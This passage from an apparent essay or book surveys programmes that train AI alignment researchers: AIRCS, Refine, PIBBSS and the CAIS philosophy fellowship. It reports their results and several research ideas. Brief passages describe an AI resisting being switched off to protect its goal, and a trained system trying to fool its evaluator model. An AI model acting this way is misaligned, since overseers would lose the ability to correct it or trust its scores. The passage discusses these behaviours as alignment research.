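The reasoning half also dealt with feelings. Salamon had talked with hundreds of people who were starting to take the prospect of transformative AI seriously, and thought this change in outlook often disturbed people more than losing a childhood religion. Some wondered whether they could ever again justify buying a cup of cocoa. Others lost interest in their hobbies or could no longer relax with friends. AIRCS therefore included "circling", a group conversation in which people try to notice what they are feeling and put it into words. One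 participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days to talk about AI.

Salamon suspected that CFAR's own techniques could make the disturbance worse. People have habits that protect them from bad ideas, such as dismissing whatever sounds absurd or distrusting people who seem distasteful. These habits also get in the way of thinking about AI, so CFAR sometimes weakened them. A person without them may accept other strange claims too easily. Salamon called this disabling people's "epistemic immune system" and guessed the effect was significant though not overwhelming.

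This is a particular problem for a program meant to produce independent thinkers. Salamon had seen some people conclude that, because AI risk is so important, they should pick somebody at MIRI and assume that person knows best, and someone who reasons that way won't propose a new theory of alignment.

Ben Pace, who organized the writing days, had several of these reactions at university. For a while, he began meetings with friends by listing ten or fifteen possible topics and ranking them by usefulness. In a comment on Salamon's essay, he described such difficulties as temporary and said that CFAR's ideas had greatly improved both his competence and his life.

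### What CFAR reported

In December 2019, CFAR (2019) reported that 12 AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research. As far as CFAR could tell, the workshops had played "a non-trivial causal role" in nine of these cases. MIRI had hired six graduates, and others had gone to organizations such as OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Three of the 12 had since left their positions and were no longer working on alignment.

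A few months earlier, CFAR had counted eight graduates in new full-time safety jobs, and roughly half of them had said that AIRCS played a substantial part. The December figure used a lower standard, "non-trivial" rather than "substantial", and relied on CFAR's judgment rather than the graduates', so it is less of an improvement than it sounds. CFAR acknowledged that it found it hard to say what people would have done without the program.

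It did not give the total number of participants. Salamon put the pace at about nine workshops a year, while the organizers advertised about one every two months. With 15 people at each, that makes roughly 170 to 260 places by the end of 2019, though some people came more than once. About one place in 14 to 22 therefore led to a safety job or internship. That seems quite good for a free five-day workshop, some of whose participants had no previous interest in the subject.

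But these figures have little to do with conceptual research. CFAR described AIRCS as a way to recruit and train programmers for technical alignment work, and a programmer can be very useful to MIRI without framing a problem or proposing a definition. CFAR also believed that the workshops helped people reason better about alignment, but it offered no measurement of this. It believed too that the workshops let MIRI get to know candidates before hiring them, which is plausible but created a difficulty for the candidates.

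### Being a student and a job candidate at once

In February 2019, Buck Shlegeris of MIRI encouraged software engineers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to apply for jobs there. Arthur, a French researcher in logic and automata theory, applied. He passed an online quiz and two interviews, and did a two-day programming task for which MIRI paid him well. MIRI also wanted to meet him at an AIRCS workshop before deciding whether to offer him an internship. He later published a long account of the experience.

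In the classes, participants were supposed to practice the techniques on a real problem. One of Arthur's biggest problems was needing a salary, and the instructor helping him with it might also have a say in whether he got one. In circling, he was supposed to be honest about his feelings among people who were considering him for a job. On the last day, he had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop without knowing whether MIRI wanted to hire him.

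Arthur's position also affected what he said about AI. In one session, Shlegeris compared the computing power of brains, and of evolution as a whole, with that of modern computers to argue that computers should soon be able to simulate both. He then asked the group what was wrong with the argument. Arthur thought the whole approach was mistaken, because programs only work after somebody has made a precise effort to get them working. He gave a milder answer because he didn't think he could easily explain the real one and suspected that it wouldn't help his application.

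This is the most worrying part of his account. The exercise was a good way to teach conceptual research because it asked people to find the flaw in an informal argument, but it could only work if they said what they thought.

Salamon had run into a similar problem as a mathematics tutor. After some months she realized she had unconsciously learned to get her students to act as if her explanations made sense, even when they didn't. Students who hope their teachers will hire them have an extra reason to act that way.

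Arthur did have one conversation that went as the organizers might have hoped. Just after the class introducing double crux, he and a staff member discussed how soon AI might match human abilities. He found that much of their disagreement was about the future of research in general. Arthur doubted that companies or universities would pay for decades of work with no quick return, while the staff were much more optimistic. He didn't know whether the class had helped him see this.

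He left without understanding why the staff thought the risk was so high, or what he could do about it. A few days later, MIRI turned him down.

Shlegeris, Arthur's recruiter, replied publicly that Arthur had misunderstood several things people said. Shlegeris had guessed beforehand that Arthur didn't know enough about AI safety to join MIRI right away, but thought he was very able and the invitation was worth the risk. The workshop had confirmed the guess. Shlegeris agreed that the double role was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better, though he believed he had warned Arthur about it. Arthur answered that it would have helped to know about the guess in advance, but conceded that his memory wasn't perfect and that he could have asked.

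Salamon replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI, and that the organizers hoped people would go into many kinds of safety work. She said Arthur's discomfort made sense to her. CFAR kept making small changes in response to comments like his, and she wondered whether it would find a better format in time.

Some people had a better experience. Edward Kmett, a well-known functional programmer, had been to eight or ten workshops and used them to learn which explanations of AI risk worked for programmers and mathematicians. But he was already working with MIRI, so he didn't have to worry about making a good impression. Another commenter thought that most people at such events enjoyed themselves and managed to ignore the hiring, but called the problem widespread and didn't know what to do about it. Arthur was glad he had gone.

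Six years later, Salamon criticized the workshops more harshly than Arthur had. In a post about CFAR's past and future, she wrote that she had been frightened about AI risk all the time. She had paid most attention to guests who might do good safety work, preferably while "thinking in MIRI-ish ways", or who might donate money or spread CFAR's ideas. She had been too tired to take much interest in guests whose skills or ways of doing research were new to CFAR. Most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, many of whom gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI.

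Arthur had suggested that MIRI warn candidates about the awkwardness or tell them its decision sooner. Either change would have made the week easier for him without affecting which guests the staff found interesting. An organization hiring for an existing research program has good reason to prefer people who already think similarly. But in a field that doesn't yet agree on its basic concepts, a teacher should probably be at least as interested in people who think differently.

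## The Refine incubator: trying to produce researchers with their own agendas

Adam Shimi, a researcher at Conjecture, wanted more people to think about alignment in ways that established researchers didn't. From August to October 2022 he ran Refine, a program for five people, hoping each would develop a radically different research agenda. A few weeks after it ended, he scored it 0 out of 5 against that goal.

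### The argument for variety

Shimi wrote in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that none of the existing approaches to alignment looked to him like a full solution. He considered many of them "productive mistakes", wrong or incomplete ideas that other researchers can build on. He also believed that important discoveries in difficult fields tend to come from combining the results of many different approaches, and seldom from a single genius. Logical induction fits this view fairly well, since Scott Garrabrant found it while trying to combine two very different algorithms. If Shimi was right, alignment needed many more people working from different starting points.

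Shimi thought newcomers faced three obstacles. One was mentoring, because a student who learns the field from an established researcher also picks up that researcher's way of describing the problem and then finds it hard to see the problem differently.

People were also discouraged because they mistakenly thought they had to read all the literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Shimi replied that a lot of good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics and philosophy. His view was much more relaxed than Nate Soares's had been when he studied for almost 500 hours before his first MIRI workshop.

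The remaining obstacle was a lack of feedback. The AI Alignment Forum gave little even to established researchers.

Removing all these obstacles at once is hard because the people best able to give feedback are the established researchers whose assumptions Shimi wanted newcomers to avoid. His solution was a "generalist" mentor who understands the problem well enough to criticize almost any idea but isn't training people for a particular agenda. He took on the role himself, and no participant had a specialist mentor.

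### How the program worked

Shimi looked first for applicants who were "relentlessly resourceful", a phrase the investor Paul Graham uses for startup founders who keep trying new approaches until something works. His second priority was access to unusual ideas. Understanding of alignment came third, partly because he assumed every applicant would have some.

He chose Paul Bricman, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Chin Ze Shen. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two were already deeply involved in the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was relatively new to it. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for the program, including travel, housing and a stipend. The program was to begin in France and then move to Conjecture's London office.

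Only two weeks were for teaching. Before the start, participants read posts by five alignment researchers with very different views of the problem. They then had a week on the history and philosophy of science and another on how anyone can come to know things about alignment. For the other ten weeks, Shimi planned a loop:

1. A participant comes up with an idea and explores it.
2. Shimi and the participant discuss what it assumes, what is interesting about it and where it fails.
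3. If they see a way to improve it, the participant follows up whatever the discussion turned up. If they don't, the participant writes the idea up and starts on another.

A newcomer would normally get far less criticism than this. The loop also gave people practice at abandoning ideas.

Shimi occasionally held a "blog post day", when participants published posts that outsiders could comment on. In *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* (2022), he wrote that he was still mostly pushing them to produce and revise ideas, and would focus more on clear presentation in October. One participant wrote nothing for that round because they were trying out a research support role.

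At AIRCS, Arthur had found it awkward to learn from people who were also judging him. Shimi saw a similar danger, so he decided to judge participants when selecting them and when reviewing the program, but to concentrate on helping them while it ran. The separation wasn't complete, because Conjecture was one of the places that might hire them afterward.

### Unbounded Atomic Optimization

Shimi wrote in his retrospective, *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), that the program had mostly consisted of feedback on ideas and discussion of two frameworks he had written about that summer.

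Unbounded Atomic Optimization describes the alignment problem but leaves out how the AI works. Optimization here means pushing the world toward a chosen set of outcomes. It is unbounded if it has a limit but nobody knows where. It is atomic if nobody can interrupt it in practice, either because it happens too fast or because stopping it would require the whole world to cooperate. The term "atomic" comes from computing, where no other process can observe an atomic operation half finished.

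Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022) gives an example of how a modest goal can lead to extreme behavior. An AI system has to make the United States produce 20 billion paper clips a year, about twice the current number. A few more factories would be enough to meet this target. But if the goal also requires near certainty that production will never fall, a system with spare power has a reason to use it to guard against anything that might interfere, including people who want to switch it off.

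The argument depends on several conditions, and researchers can investigate each one. They might look for goals that require less certainty, or ask whether anyone would realistically give an AI system a goal like this.

Shimi also saw the framework as a way to generate research agendas. You start with the general problem and add an assumption about where the optimization comes from. If it comes from neural networks trained with today's methods, you get prosaic alignment. If it comes from learning algorithms like those in the human brain, you get Steve Byrnes's research, and if it comes from the economy, you get something like Andrew Critch's. A newcomer could look for an assumption that nobody had tried yet.

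Shimi argued that this general danger is at least as probable as any particular story about AI catastrophe, because each story is one way for it to happen. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the danger is probable, since several unlikely stories can add up to something still unlikely. He acknowledged that the framework assumes the problem is difficult. If AI improves slowly enough for people to notice mistakes and correct them, the optimization isn't atomic.

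### Epistemological vigilance

The other framework is a habit of looking for hidden assumptions. Shimi took its name from three French sociologists, who had borrowed it from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. A sociologist might make a hidden assumption by asking children to sort their games into three categories and then treating the result as evidence that the categories are real, even though the children had no others to choose from.

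*Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing.

| Assumption | Where it works | Why it might fail for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| The forces involved have known limits | Designing a bridge | Nobody knows how much a future system could do |
| Researchers can examine what they are studying | Fluids or brains | In 2022, the systems that worried people most didn't exist |
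| They can fail and try again | The Apollo program, where equipment broke constantly in tests | One failure could be catastrophic |
| Present possibilities are a good guide to the future | Gas in a box | Strong optimization makes improbable outcomes likely |
| They can study the thing in isolation | Physics experiments | A system could exploit whatever the model leaves out, as hackers can learn secrets from a chip's power use |
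| It responds simply to interventions | Objects under Newton's laws | A system may find another route to the same result, as a cancer can when a drug blocks one signaling pathway |

The problems can make one another worse. For example, researchers could address the lack of advanced systems by waiting to study them until they exist, but this is dangerous if people don't get a second try.

Shimi wanted researchers to consider each of the six assumptions and be ready to defend it, though he didn't insist that all six were false. This is useful training in criticism and gives beginners specific questions to ask about a proposal, but it is less helpful for coming up with one.

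### What the participants wrote

Chin had been an engineer in the oil and gas industry, where people make a process safe by identifying the ways it could fail, estimating how likely each one is and guarding against them. After Refine's first week of readings and discussions, Chin wrote about having missed the point of the alignment problem until then. Chin had thought that killing everyone was just one small possibility among the many things a misaligned AI system might do, and that it would take extremely bad luck.

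Chin now thought that looking for specific failures had made the general argument hard to see. It helped to imagine the AI as an immensely powerful person who has no idea what a human being is and removes people simply because they are in the way.

In the first week, Chin learned the standard view of the problem and came to see an engineer's approach to safety as an obstacle, even though it was just the kind of outside perspective Refine was looking for. Chin did not abandon that approach, and proposed treating AI safety as a technical engineering safety problem in the title of the next post, a week later, as listed in GreaterWrong's *Refine* (2022), a list of posts connected with the program.

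Bricman wrote more than anyone else at Refine. *Hypothesis Subspace* collects a series of alignment proposals he was exploring there. One of them, the oversight league, starts from a familiar problem with training an AI system by having a second model, the evaluator, score its behavior according to an approximation of human values. If the evaluator never changes, a capable enough system will learn to get high scores without behaving well.

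Bricman therefore proposed training the system and the evaluator together. The system keeps trying to fool the evaluator, and the evaluator learns from each attempt. The evaluator also gets extra training that the system doesn't, so that it stays slightly ahead. Bricman listed five assumptions behind the plan and considered what would follow if each was false.

One of Bricman's assumptions was that evaluators can be ranked from weak to strong. A reader offered the counterexample of a very simple evaluator that almost any system can fool, but that recognizes the code of one particular system and rejects everything that system does. That system might fool the strongest evaluator in existence and still fail against this weak one. Bricman agreed that this was probably his most fragile assumption.

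Shimi raised a more serious objection. The evaluator starts with a fixed set of examples of good behavior, and many different value systems fit those examples. Bricman had given no clear reason to think training would lead to the right value system, and he conceded that he wasn't sure it would.

This was a good use of the program's method, because Bricman had stated his assumptions clearly enough for other people to attack them, and their criticism exposed real weaknesses. But the proposal wasn't a radical departure. Bricman said prosaic alignment had inspired much of it and compared it to Paul Christiano's iterated amplification.

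Gietelink Oldenziel mostly wrote short notes, several of which he summarized in *Refine: what helped me write more?* (2022). One explains why an AI system's abilities might improve suddenly. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. An apparent leap in ability may therefore come from a small improvement in accuracy. This is a small example of deconfusion, because it replaces a vague idea about sudden jumps with a mechanism that people can look for.

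He also said that lowering his expectations, leaving drafts alone for a while and working with other people had helped him write, though collaboration often failed when goals or tastes differed. Being in Conjecture's office had made a big difference, since he was surrounded by people interested in alignment there, whereas at home he was the only one.

### The results

By November, two of the five participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but Shimi didn't consider these radically different from established approaches. A third was still working out an agenda. Another had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow. The fifth felt they needed to learn more before working directly on alignment. Nobody had met the original goal, so Shimi gave the program 0 out of 5.

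He was happy with much of the rest. Participants had become more productive and had met many alignment researchers. In a survey at the end, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the participants were answering someone who had spent three months helping them.

Participants published about 25 posts on the AI Alignment Forum, some of which Shimi found exciting. GreaterWrong's list includes 19 posts by participants: eight by Bricman, seven by Chin, three by Gietelink Oldenziel and one by Linsefors. Reader scores ranged from 6 to 54. The two highest went to Gietelink Oldenziel's list of posts he would never write and Chin's account of missing the point. None of Bricman's proposals scored above 30. These scores aren't evidence that anyone had found an exciting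 new direction.

Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end. He acknowledged that some participants had already been working in alignment and that other comments were negative, but he gave the praise extra weight because people in the field are usually critical. This is reasonable, but understanding a problem is a lower standard than having a promising new idea about it. Before the program, Byrnes, Evan Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth had agreed to look at some of the participants' work and say whether it excited them. *What I Learned Running Refine* doesn't report their answers.

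### Shimi's diagnosis

Shimi concluded that he hadn't pursued the goal hard enough, starting with recruitment. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (people interested in the kind of reasoning CFAR taught), so the applicants had a lot in common, and linguists or sociologists, for example, were unlikely to apply.

He also thought he should have selected more strictly for four traits. To do independent conceptual research right after a program, someone needs to want to start as soon as possible, tolerate the emotional and material difficulties, generate ideas, and make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well by these standards, but each had at least one trait to improve.

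He also regretted how he had taught the participants. He wished they had built a detailed model of the alignment problem much earlier, by finding holes in existing accounts, surveying current research and doing exercises such as working out how a piece of research could lead to a solution. They eventually built one, but if they had started with it, he would have spent much less effort translating their ideas into something relevant to alignment.

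Recruitment is the most convincing part of this explanation, since people who read the same websites are likely to have similar ideas. The four traits explain less, because almost anyone could improve on at least one of them, probably including many researchers who did develop their own agendas. The traits are also just as useful for pursuing a conventional agenda as a strange one.

Better early teaching would probably have made the participants' ideas more relevant, but it might have worked against Refine's goal, because it would also have given everyone the same starting assumptions. Shimi had made this complaint about mentoring, and he had criticized AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, for being strongly shaped by the assumptions of one researcher, Richard Ngo. Refine had the same weakness, because both of its main frameworks came from Shimi and reflected his belief that alignment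 is very hard. Several specialist mentors would at least have disagreed with one another. But teaching less wouldn't be enough to solve this, because someone who knows nothing about alignment can easily produce ideas that are new but irrelevant.

By November, Shimi had decided against a second cohort and doubted that he had chosen the right goal. He now thought that training people to find new directions leaves the next generation to work out what would solve the problem.

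### Was the score premature?

A few weeks is very little time to judge a research agenda, as Garrabrant's years of work on logical uncertainty suggest. When Shimi invited applications, he also described a more modest aim, that each participant would leave with an idea worth funding for another six months. Two participants were already pursuing their own ideas, so a score of zero makes the program look worse than it was.

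But people can recognize a new approach sooner than they can tell whether it works. In November, Shimi could reasonably say that two of the ideas resembled existing research, even before anyone knew how good they were. The score was most clearly premature for the participant who was still developing an agenda.

Leake later founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit for agent foundations research. Leake wrote in *Orthogonal* that several promising researchers intended to work there full-time, and predicted significant progress within months to years. Its main agenda was QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval" (*the QACI alignment plan*). The idea is to give an AI system a mathematically defined goal based on what a person would have answered, after some time to think, if they had received a different question.

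This was much closer to what Shimi had wanted than anything he reported in November, because Leake had an agenda with its own name and an organization to pursue it. But Leake described the agenda as a form of agent foundations and said that Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's view of AI risk, so the agenda was more independent than radically different. Refine may not deserve much of the credit, since all but one of its participants had thought a great deal about alignment before they arrived. Orthogonal hoped to run its own fellowship for people already interested in its research, if it could raise enough money.

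## PIBBSS and the recruitment of researchers from other disciplines

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021. It held its first fellowship the same summer as Refine and recruited biologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and economists. Refine, by contrast, advertised mostly to people who read the same websites, and their ideas were less varied than Adam Shimi had hoped.

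### Why recruit outsiders

The AI systems that most worried alignment researchers didn't exist yet in 2022, but people had studied brains, ant colonies and markets for generations. In a later call for applications, PIBBSS described its premise as an "epistemic bet" that people can understand important parts of the alignment problem through parallels between natural and artificial intelligence.

Some questions in other disciplines closely parallel questions in alignment. Alignment researchers ask about AI systems what economists ask about employees, which is how an employer can get good work out of someone whose interests differ from the employer's. They also share a question with neuroscientists, who study how a brain that learns from rewards comes to have goals.

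People with a doctorate also have much of the general research skill that MIRI and Refine were trying to develop, because they have had to find an unanswered question, give up on approaches that failed and finish a project. If that skill carries over to alignment, a program only has to teach its fellows about the field, which is far easier than teaching them to do research.

Research habits from other disciplines might not carry over to conceptual alignment research, which offers few experiments. A biologist, for example, learns which questions are worth asking partly by watching experiments succeed or fail over many years. Parallels between natural and artificial systems can also mislead, and PIBBSS wanted its fellows to stay alert to the differences. It was wary of mixing disciplines for its own sake.

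### The first fellowship

PIBBSS received 121 applications in 2022, gave about 60 applicants a work task, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20. Roughly five of those accepted were philosophers, four were neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, and four came from physics or complex systems research. The rest were three biologists, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. PIBBSS had also invited sociologists and legal theorists, but had little success attracting people from the theoretical social sciences.

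Only four of the 20 fellows had any experience of technical discussions about AI risk, and six knew almost nothing about the subject. The fellows therefore began with a six-week reading group before the fellowship itself. The first retreat, near Oxford, covered the main arguments about AI risk and had introductory lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning. It also had a session on epistemological vigilance, the habit Shimi taught at Refine of looking for hidden assumptions.

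Over the next 12 weeks, each fellow worked on a project with help from one of 14 mentors. Fellows received $3,000 a month and could work from an office in Prague. They had weekly check-ins and heard a talk about every two weeks. At the second retreat, near Prague, they presented their work and practiced double crux on scientific disagreements. One such disagreement was over whether representations play a different role in human thought than in the workings of a single cell.

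The organizers judged that at least six to ten fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. One project was about how the brain generates its own rewards, and another was about how well people could resist manipulation by future AI systems. The organizers also believed the program had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little about alignment before. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, six said the fellowship had been a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and two said it had been about as good.

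These are respectable results for people new to the field, but outsiders couldn't check most of them. The organizers did not publish assessments of individual projects, and "six to ten" is a wide range for a group of 20. They thought the shortage of written output was perhaps the program's main weakness.

When a reader asked why the review didn't link to the work it praised, an organizer explained that much of it was still unpublished. Some fellows had submitted papers to academic venues, and some wanted to develop their ideas further. Other projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's research.

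The organizers attributed part of the delay to academic careers. Postdocs need papers, which take much longer than forum posts, so other alignment researchers had to wait to criticize the ideas. Some of the missing output arrived later. According to PIBBSS, a 2022 project on whether reinforcement learning can model how learning changes as a person develops became a cognitive science conference paper in 2024.

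### Which skills carried over

The most useful part of the 2022 review compares kinds of project, which the organizers grouped by the area of alignment they were meant to contribute to.

| Kind of project | Fellows (approx.) | Projects | What the organizers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 | Among the most consistent progress |
| Complex systems | 4 | 3 | Among the most consistent progress |
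| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 | Among the most consistent progress |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 | Uneven progress, and less excitement among mentors |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | No comparison given |
| Experiments with machine learning | 2 | 2 | No comparison given |

PIBBSS attributed the difference to vocabulary. Agent foundations researchers ask what it means for an agent to have a goal or to choose rationally, and philosophers and cognitive scientists already ask much the same questions in much the same words. The program only had to nudge fellows toward the versions of their questions that bear on alignment.

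Prosaic projects required fellows to translate ideas from their own field into machine learning, often where nobody had done so before. An evolutionary biologist might want to use a result about natural selection to explain how a neural network acquires its goals. But natural selection acts on a population whose members vary and reproduce, whereas ordinary training adjusts a single network a little at a time. The biologist has to decide what in the training process corresponds to an organism, to offspring and to fitness, and may find that nothing does. Telling a real correspondence from a superficial one takes a good knowledge of machine learning, and the prosaic projects that succeeded came mostly from fellows who already had it.

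This is plausible, but there were only five projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment, so a "strong correlation" with knowledge of machine learning might rest on two or three people. Even among the easier projects, the organizers thought only about half had gained momentum.

The prosaic projects may also have looked worse than the theoretical ones partly because their failures were easier to see. If a biologist draws a false parallel between evolution and the training of a language model, someone who knows language models can point out the mistake. But it may take years to find out whether a philosopher's new concept of agency helps anyone understand real AI systems. PIBBSS acknowledged that any benefit from the theoretical projects would be mostly indirect.

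Even so, the finding counts against the idea that conceptual skill is a general ability that applies to any problem. The fellows seem to have been good at clarifying concepts they already knew well, and much worse at clarifying unfamiliar ones.

PIBBSS decided to teach more machine learning and to give more weight to experience with it when choosing fellows for prosaic projects. It also became less willing to accept people without graduate-level research experience, who had struggled and would have needed more structure. This was sensible, but it meant PIBBSS would rely more on universities to teach people how to do research.

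### More structure and more experience in 2023

Ammann ran the second fellowship with Dušan Nešić, who managed operations. In their review, Nora and Dusan (2024) describe a cohort of 18 fellows and 11 mentors, as well as several changes meant to produce more finished work over the summer.

Fellows now wrote three reports, at the start, middle and end. In each they set out their research goal, their plan, how the work might reduce risks from AI, and their progress. They also did a pre-mortem, applying CFAR's unfinished-essay exercise to a whole research project. All the fellows worked remotely for the first half of the program, then spent six weeks together in Prague, where PIBBSS provided housing and an office. The summer ended with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors.

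The organizers were much more excited about the results than they had been in 2022. In their list of projects, they marked only one fellow as having submitted no written work. Another fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during the six weeks in Prague.

It is hard to know how much the new structure helped, because the fellows had also changed. On average they had about three more years of research experience than the first cohort, and the typical fellow was now finishing a doctorate or already had one. Fellows with that much experience would probably have written more under the old structure too.

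In one of the projects, Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, studied how courts could discourage companies from taking catastrophic risks with AI. Ordinary damages don't work well for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it and no insurer would cover it. Weil proposed holding developers liable even when they hadn't been negligent, and adding punitive damages to account for the uninsurable risk. His argument used existing legal concepts, which he could apply to AI almost directly. The work concerns AI governance, though, and doesn't address how to align a system.

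Matthew Lutz had studied army ants, which together can do things that no single ant can. He ran experiments to test whether a group of language models could similarly develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. His work on ants could give him ideas about what to look for, but only experiments on the models could show whether the parallel held.

One fellow who tried applying methods from computational neuroscience to research on the insides of AI models reported that they "don't import one-to-one" and that some might not translate into anything useful. This agrees with the 2022 finding.

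A few of the 2023 fellows had no mentor. The organizers allowed this only when they liked the research idea and had good evidence that the person could work alone, and they thought it had essentially worked well. This is encouraging for a field with so few mentors, but the approach depends on choosing people who need little teaching, so it doesn't help beginners much.

### A theoretical project: Martín Soto on updateless decisions

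Martín Soto worked on decision theory with Abram Demski, who had earlier worked with Scott Garrabrant on logical uncertainty. The project began with a well-known puzzle in which someone who can predict your choices perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $10,000 only if they predict that you would have paid on heads.

Before the toss, it is clearly better to be the kind of person who pays:

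½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average.

Once the coin has landed heads, however, paying just costs you $100. An agent that considers only its present situation will refuse, and because the predictor knows this, the agent never gets the $10,000 either. An updateless agent pays because it follows whichever policy looked best before the toss.

Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a far-off digit of pi, where even means heads and odd means tails. An agent could work out the digit just by thinking. If it learns that the digit is even before deciding what to do, paying again looks like a pure loss. It has to choose its policy as if it hadn't yet done the calculation.

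When an agent is uncertain about a coin toss, the obvious point of view from which to choose a policy is the moment before the toss. Mathematical uncertainty has no such moment, because an agent's beliefs improve gradually as it thinks. In Garrabrant's logical induction, for example, early prices can be badly wrong and later ones are much better. An agent that settles its policy early relies on poor beliefs, but one that waits may already have learned something it would have done better not to act on.

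Soto started from a list of desirable properties, as earlier researchers had done with logical uncertainty. One was a version of tiling, which researchers had studied at MIRI's early workshops. Roughly, tiling means that an agent shouldn't wish it could bind its future self to a different choice. According to Nora and Dusan, Soto found an algorithm that has many of the desired properties but lacks some important ones, and worked out where the properties conflict.

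A partial failure like this can be good conceptual research. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a later post for general readers, explains why being updateless may not be enough for very intelligent AI systems to avoid destructive conflicts with one another, though people had sometimes assumed it was.

The game of chicken shows the difficulty. Two drivers race toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If you wait to see what the other driver does, they can lock their steering wheel and force you to give way, but if you lock yours first, without learning anything about them, you may both crash. Soto argued that no rule can settle in advance how much your actions should depend on what you learn, because the answer depends on what you already believe about other agents. Two updateless agents with different beliefs could therefore commit to incompatible plans.

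Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents never need to stay ignorant, because they respond to information in the way their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and admitted to caricaturing this a little for lay readers, but replied that the past self still has to decide which responses to allow, and may decide badly.

Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As an AI system becomes more capable, it can beat humans at Go more easily, but not copies of itself. Similarly, more intelligent agents could find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to cheat. Their ability to cooperate might improve faster than their ability to cheat, but people can't assume that it will.

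Another reader found Soto's technical report very helpful and drew a different lesson from it. This reader thought being updateless about mathematics was so messy that they preferred an agent that chooses its policy without using its observations but always uses what it calculates, even if that meant giving up some of the desired properties.

The two fields' shared vocabulary made this discussion possible, but Soto and one reader still had to find out that they were using similar words for different things. Soto had called an agent "dynamically unstable" if it wants to commit to paying and then doesn't pay. The reader, who knew the academic literature, pointed out that philosophers have a standard theory of an agent that foresees its own refusal and never plans to pay. They call this agent dynamically consistent because it never departs from its plan. Soto's term was about whether an agent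 needs commitments. The reader also cited related work in philosophy going back to 1982.

Demski gave a 20% chance that Soto would "clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment before we all die". Even at those odds, this is high praise, though it is better evidence of Soto's ability than of what the fellowship taught. Demski continued to work on the subject, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several updateless kinds. These agents reason with probabilities, so they avoid the Löbian obstacle that had stopped MIRI's agents from trusting their own proofs.

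### A fellowship only for philosophers

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, tried recruiting from a single discipline, philosophy. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) invited doctoral students and postdocs to work on conceptual problems from January to August, and offered a $60,000 grant and help with housing and student fees. About a dozen philosophers took part, some of them already professors.

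The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* says the fellowship's organizers thought philosophers were well suited to the work because they specialize in imprecise, hard-to-define problems. The organizers listed 13 guest speakers, nine from philosophy or ethics and four from AI research.

Elliott Thornley's work is a good example of what a philosopher can contribute. Alignment researchers often assume that a very capable AI system will act as if it is maximizing the expected value of something, usually because they think any other agent could be led through a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Thornley's draft "There Are No Coherence Theorems" argues that no theorem shows other agents are vulnerable in this way.

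Suppose an agent prefers $10 to $9 but can't say how either compares with a concert ticket. It might swap $10 for the ticket, then swap the ticket for $9, and end up a dollar poorer. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the $10, it refuses the $9 and keeps the ticket. It never has to decide what the ticket is worth, so it isn't maximizing anything. If capable agents don't have to be maximizers, there may be more ways to design safe ones.

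Thornley could do this with existing vocabulary, because philosophers have long argued about preferences and rational choice. Other fellows also examined assumptions in the literature. J. Dmitri Gallow, for instance, wrote about the claim that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to seek power.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 18 original papers by the fellows "thus far", and its *AISN #28* (2023) gives a total of 21 at the end of the year. The fellows also started three workshops at philosophy conferences and two books. A special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, co-edited by one of the fellows, received more than 30 submissions.

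In 2022, PIBBSS saw academic incentives as an obstacle because fellows held back their ideas in order to write papers. The Center for AI Safety used the same incentives. A special issue gives philosophers a reason to work on alignment that their departments will recognize, and it can reach people who would never apply for a fellowship. Many fellows put drafts online months before a journal could have published them. The earliest draft on the fellowship's page, Thornley's, is dated February 20, less than two months after the program began.

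The philosophers had advantages that make a direct comparison with PIBBSS unfair. They had seven months rather than three, and they all wrote for a discipline in which one person can produce a paper by reading and thinking. They were also well funded. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000, or about $119,000 per fellow, though part of the grant paid for a workshop and competition prizes. PIBBSS later estimated that an additional fellow cost about $30,000 for three months.

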